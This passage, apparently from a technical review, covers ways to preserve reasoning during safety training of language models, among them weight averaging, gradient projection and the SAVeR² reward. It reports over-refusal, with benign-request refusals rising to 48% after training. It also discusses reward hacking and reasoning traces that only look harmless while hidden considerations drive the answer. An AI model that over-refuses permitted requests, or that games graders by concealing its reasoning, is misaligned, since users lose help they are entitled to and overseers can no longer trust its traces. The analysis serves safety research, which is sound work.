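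Over-refusal doesn't necessarily pass from teacher to student. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the safety teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students did not over-refuse. The researchers counted the students' refusals by searching for set phrases, so they could have missed refusals that were worded differently.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied how self-distillation affects stated confidence when the teacher has seen extra information, such as a worked solution. The teacher has good reason to be sure, but the student may copy its certainty without having seen that information. Average confidence rose in all eight comparisons, across two models, two tasks and two methods. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, one method raised it from 90% to 97%.

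The paper says that distillation made overconfidence worse, but in its figures the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight cases, because accuracy rose more than confidence. In the science example, the gap fell from 59 points to 48. Confidence could still become less informative. With the same method, the chance that Qwen3-8B gave a correct answer strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9% on a tool-use test.

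Zhang and colleagues fixed this by replacing the confidence in the training text with the student's actual success rate over several attempts at the question. On tool use, Qwen3-8B's calibration error was 0.13 with this fix, compared with 0.30 under the second of the two methods, and its accuracy was 71% rather than 66%. The fix normally requires answers that a program can check. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that weighting tokens differently in the distillation loss also lowered calibration error on MATH-500 and raised accuracy.

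An earlier checkpoint used as a teacher to repair lost reasoning is not given a worked solution, so it shouldn't pass on the false certainty that comes from having one. But the model being repaired may still copy the checkpoint's own level of confidence. If the checkpoint came straight from training on right-or-wrong rewards, recovering its reasoning could also bring back its tendency to guess.

### Averaging the weights

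A developer with checkpoints from before and after the late stage can mix them without any training:

w = (1 − λ) · w_before + λ · w_after

Setting λ to 0 gives the earlier model, and setting it to 1 gives the later one. The developer tests several values and keeps the one with the best balance.

The curvature account suggests why this can work. If the earlier model was at a minimum of the reasoning loss, the damage grows with the square of the distance moved, so moving halfway to the later model causes only a quarter of the damage. Moving halfway keeps half of the preference gain if the reward rises steadily along the path, and three quarters if the reward curves to a peak at the later model. The trade-off is worse if the earlier model wasn't at a minimum, because part of the damage then grows in direct proportion to the distance.

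Lin and colleagues provided the main early evidence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on preferences and found that averaging balanced preference scores and older skills better than the many other remedies they tried. Mixing different layers in different proportions improved the balance further. But the model was an ordinary language model, and the tests didn't depend on long reasoning traces. Long traces might be more fragile, since a slightly higher chance of error at each step adds up over thousands of tokens.

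Wang and colleagues tested a related edit on a reasoning model, a Qwen3-8B student that had learned school maths from a GRPO teacher. They compared how the student's and teacher's weights had changed from the original model. In the attention layers, they rotated the student's change to match the teacher's as closely as possible, then subtracted 40% of the part of the teacher's change that still didn't match. AIME 2025 accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.0%, within a point of the original model, and GSM8K accuracy stayed high at 93.5%. The AIME gain is ten more correct answers out of 240, from eight attempts at each of 30 problems, so chance could explain some of it. The result shows that changing weights directly can recover reasoning, but this edit doesn't average the models' weights, and the researchers didn't test its effect on refusals or confidence.

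Averaging could easily restore unsafe behaviour along with reasoning. In the earlier example, safety training raised refusals from 50% to 95% on harmful requests and from 1% to 10% on harmless ones. If the log-odds of refusing change steadily between the two sets of weights, the halfway model refuses 81% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 people asking about dangerous doses, 20 of whom intend harm, it would answer about 4 harmful requests instead of 1 and refuse about 32 harmless ones instead of 98. Whether that is better depends on how much harm the extra answers could do, so a developer can't choose λ from maths scores alone.

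### Restricting the update

A developer can also use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point during the late stage, but the penalty applies only on prompts in the training set. In distillation, the advantage averaged over the student's own tokens is the negative of the student's KL divergence from the teacher. Distilling on maths prompts from the checkpoint saved before the late stage is therefore much like applying the KL penalty on those prompts, where the reasoning needs protection.

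Low-rank training directly limits how the weights can change. It freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restricts how many directions the matrix can move in, but not how far it moves, and reasoning may degrade quickly along one of those directions. Low-rank training therefore doesn't guarantee that old behaviour survives. In the study where distillation on harmless instructions eroded refusals, all the updates were low-rank.

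On-policy distillation tends to produce compact updates without an explicit constraint. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the students' weights moved about 55% as far as those of their GRPO teachers. The 64 strongest directions accounted for 69% of the students' squared weight change, compared with 40% of the teachers'. The students also forgot less, but the researchers caution that they haven't shown the compact updates were the reason.

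Freezing is more selective. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes RPSA, a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning while the model undergoes safety training. It ranks weights by the diagonal of the Fisher information. For each weight, this is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the model's outputs, so a high value means a small change to the weight noticeably changes what the model writes. In the two-weight example, RPSA would freeze x and leave y free.

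The diagonal treats each weight separately, which can mislead. If reasoning depends only on the difference between two weights, changing both by the same amount does no harm, but changing only one does. The diagonal gives both weights equal importance and doesn't distinguish these cases. A similar importance-weighted measure only partly explained forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy experiment, so freezing weights by importance would probably prevent only some of the damage.

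Gradient projection restricts the direction of each step. In SAVeR², Sun and colleagues compute a safety gradient s and a reasoning gradient g. If the two conflict, so that s·g is negative, they replace s with

s′ = s − (s·g / ‖g‖²) g

If the safety gradient is s = (−3, 4) and the reasoning gradient is g = (1, 0), their dot product is −3 and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 4). A training step using the corrected gradient still improves safety but, to first order, no longer raises the reasoning loss. If the gradients don't conflict, s stays the same.

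The paper's claim that this eliminates the safety tax is too strong. The guarantee doesn't account for curvature, and each gradient comes from a small batch. The method also computes g from the reasoning problems that conflict least with safety, so that the correction removes less of the safety signal. This leaves out the problems that a safety step would damage most.

The table brings together results for three restrictions.

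| Restriction | Model | Reasoning, % | Safety, % | Matched run without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, on-policy preference reward (*Beyond SFT*) | R1-distilled 7B | 54.5 → 55.9, four tests | 26 → 66, refusals on AIR-Bench | No |
| Low-rank update, rewritten safety data | s1.1-7B | 57.8 → 59.2, four tests | 38 → 99, safe answers | No |
| Gradient projection (Sun and colleagues) | R1-distilled 7B | 90.6 without, 93.1 with, MATH-500 | 98.9 without, 99.6 with, StrongReject | Yes |

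The first two rows compare the model before and after safety training, so they show that a restricted run can improve safety without a measured loss in reasoning, but not that the restriction was responsible. Only the projection result isolates the effect of the restriction, and it suggests a modest benefit to reasoning without reducing safety. These tests measured accuracy and safety, not whether a restricted model's wrong answers are less convincing. They may not be, because a tight limit on divergence may favour changes of style, which need little divergence, as an earlier section explained.

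### Making part of the safety reward checkable

SAVeR², published in November 2026, is a three-stage method that combines the projection with a more detailed safety reward, which is intended to distort the model less than a general preference score would.

The first stage is a brief supervised warm-up on 100 harmful prompts. A stronger model writes the example responses. In the reasoning trace, it assesses the request, identifies the harmful purpose and explains why it is harmful. In the answer, it refuses and suggests something safe. In the second stage, the warmed-up model tries a large pool of safety and reasoning prompts, and the researchers discard the easiest tenth and keep mostly those of medium difficulty. Training on randomly chosen prompts failed to converge.

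The third stage is GRPO on safety and reasoning prompts together. Programs check the maths and code. For harmful prompts, the reward is the sum of four scores between 0 and 1:

R = R_reasoning + R_harmless + R_consistent + R_useful

The four scores are, in order, for a trace that identifies the risk, harmless content in both the trace and the answer, agreement between the two, and constructive advice. Suppose someone asks for an email that tricks people into revealing bank details. A response that recognises the fraud, refuses and explains how to spot such emails might earn nearly 4. One that recognises the fraud in its trace but then writes the email would keep the first score and lose most of the rest.

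Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but the safety scores are checkable only in the sense that GPT-4o assigns them using specific guidelines, which another language model writes for each prompt. People agreed with GPT-4o on 90 to 94% of the scores in a sample. That is good for this kind of grading, but much less reliable than checking whether a number matches the correct answer.

The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model. The safety average includes tests of the trace, and the other average covers maths, coding and general knowledge.

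| Training | Safety | Maths, coding, knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| Warm-up only | 49.7 | 63.9 |
| STAR-1, supervised | 82.8 | 61.5 |
| AlphaAlign | 67.8 | 60.0 |
| GRPO, single safety reward | 78.7 | 61.8 |
| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 64.8 |

SAVeR² has the best safety score and the smallest loss of the methods that greatly improved safety. The average does not show the six-point drop in coding described earlier. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the second average rose slightly, by 1.5 and 0.5 points. Much of the safety lead comes from a test of whether the trace identifies the risk, a skill the rewards train directly. On that test, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 25% to 78%, and the full DeepSeek-R1 from 38% to 73%.

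A checkable reward is not always enough to preserve reasoning. AlphaAlign's fixed labels make its reward easy to check, yet in these tests the 7-billion-parameter model lost 5.5 points and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 9. The mixture of tasks seems to matter too. When Sun and colleagues removed the maths and code prompts from SAVeR², scores fell by 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 3.6 on LiveCodeBench, while refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

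The method also caused over-refusal. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5% of harmless requests across three tests. After SAVeR², it refused 48%. Adding harmless prompts that look dangerous to the training, and rewarding the model for answering them, reduced this to 22% but lowered the average safety score on two tests from 99% to 96%. The main safety results match those of the version trained without these prompts, so the maths and coding scores in the table appear to come from that version too. It is unclear how well the model reasons when trained with the added prompts.

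### What a safety grader misses

A safety score doesn't measure whether an answer is true. A neatly argued wrong answer to a maths problem can count as harmless, and so can a confident but wrong date for the opening of a bridge. SAVeR² has separate checks for maths problems, but none for a factual question that appears in neither set of prompts. Its usefulness score could even favour confident-sounding advice, because it has no term for stated confidence. Sun and colleagues did not test calibration or how often people accept the model's wrong answers.

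The grader also has no information about who is asking. It judges the paracetamol question against written guidelines, which already include a decision about whether to treat the request as dangerous. Splitting the reward into four parts makes that decision easier to inspect, but doesn't help get it right. Even if the grader agrees with human annotators on a sample of responses, long training can still lead to reward hacking.

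Scoring the trace may be the riskiest part of the design. Rewarding a trace for being harmless discourages the model from working out dangerous details there, which is useful if users can read it, but it also rewards a trace that only looks harmless. Google's small training run with a trace-based reward, described earlier, had a similar problem. SAVeR²'s consistency score offers some protection because it penalises an answer that contradicts the trace, but it can't detect a harmful consideration that influenced the answer without appearing in the text.
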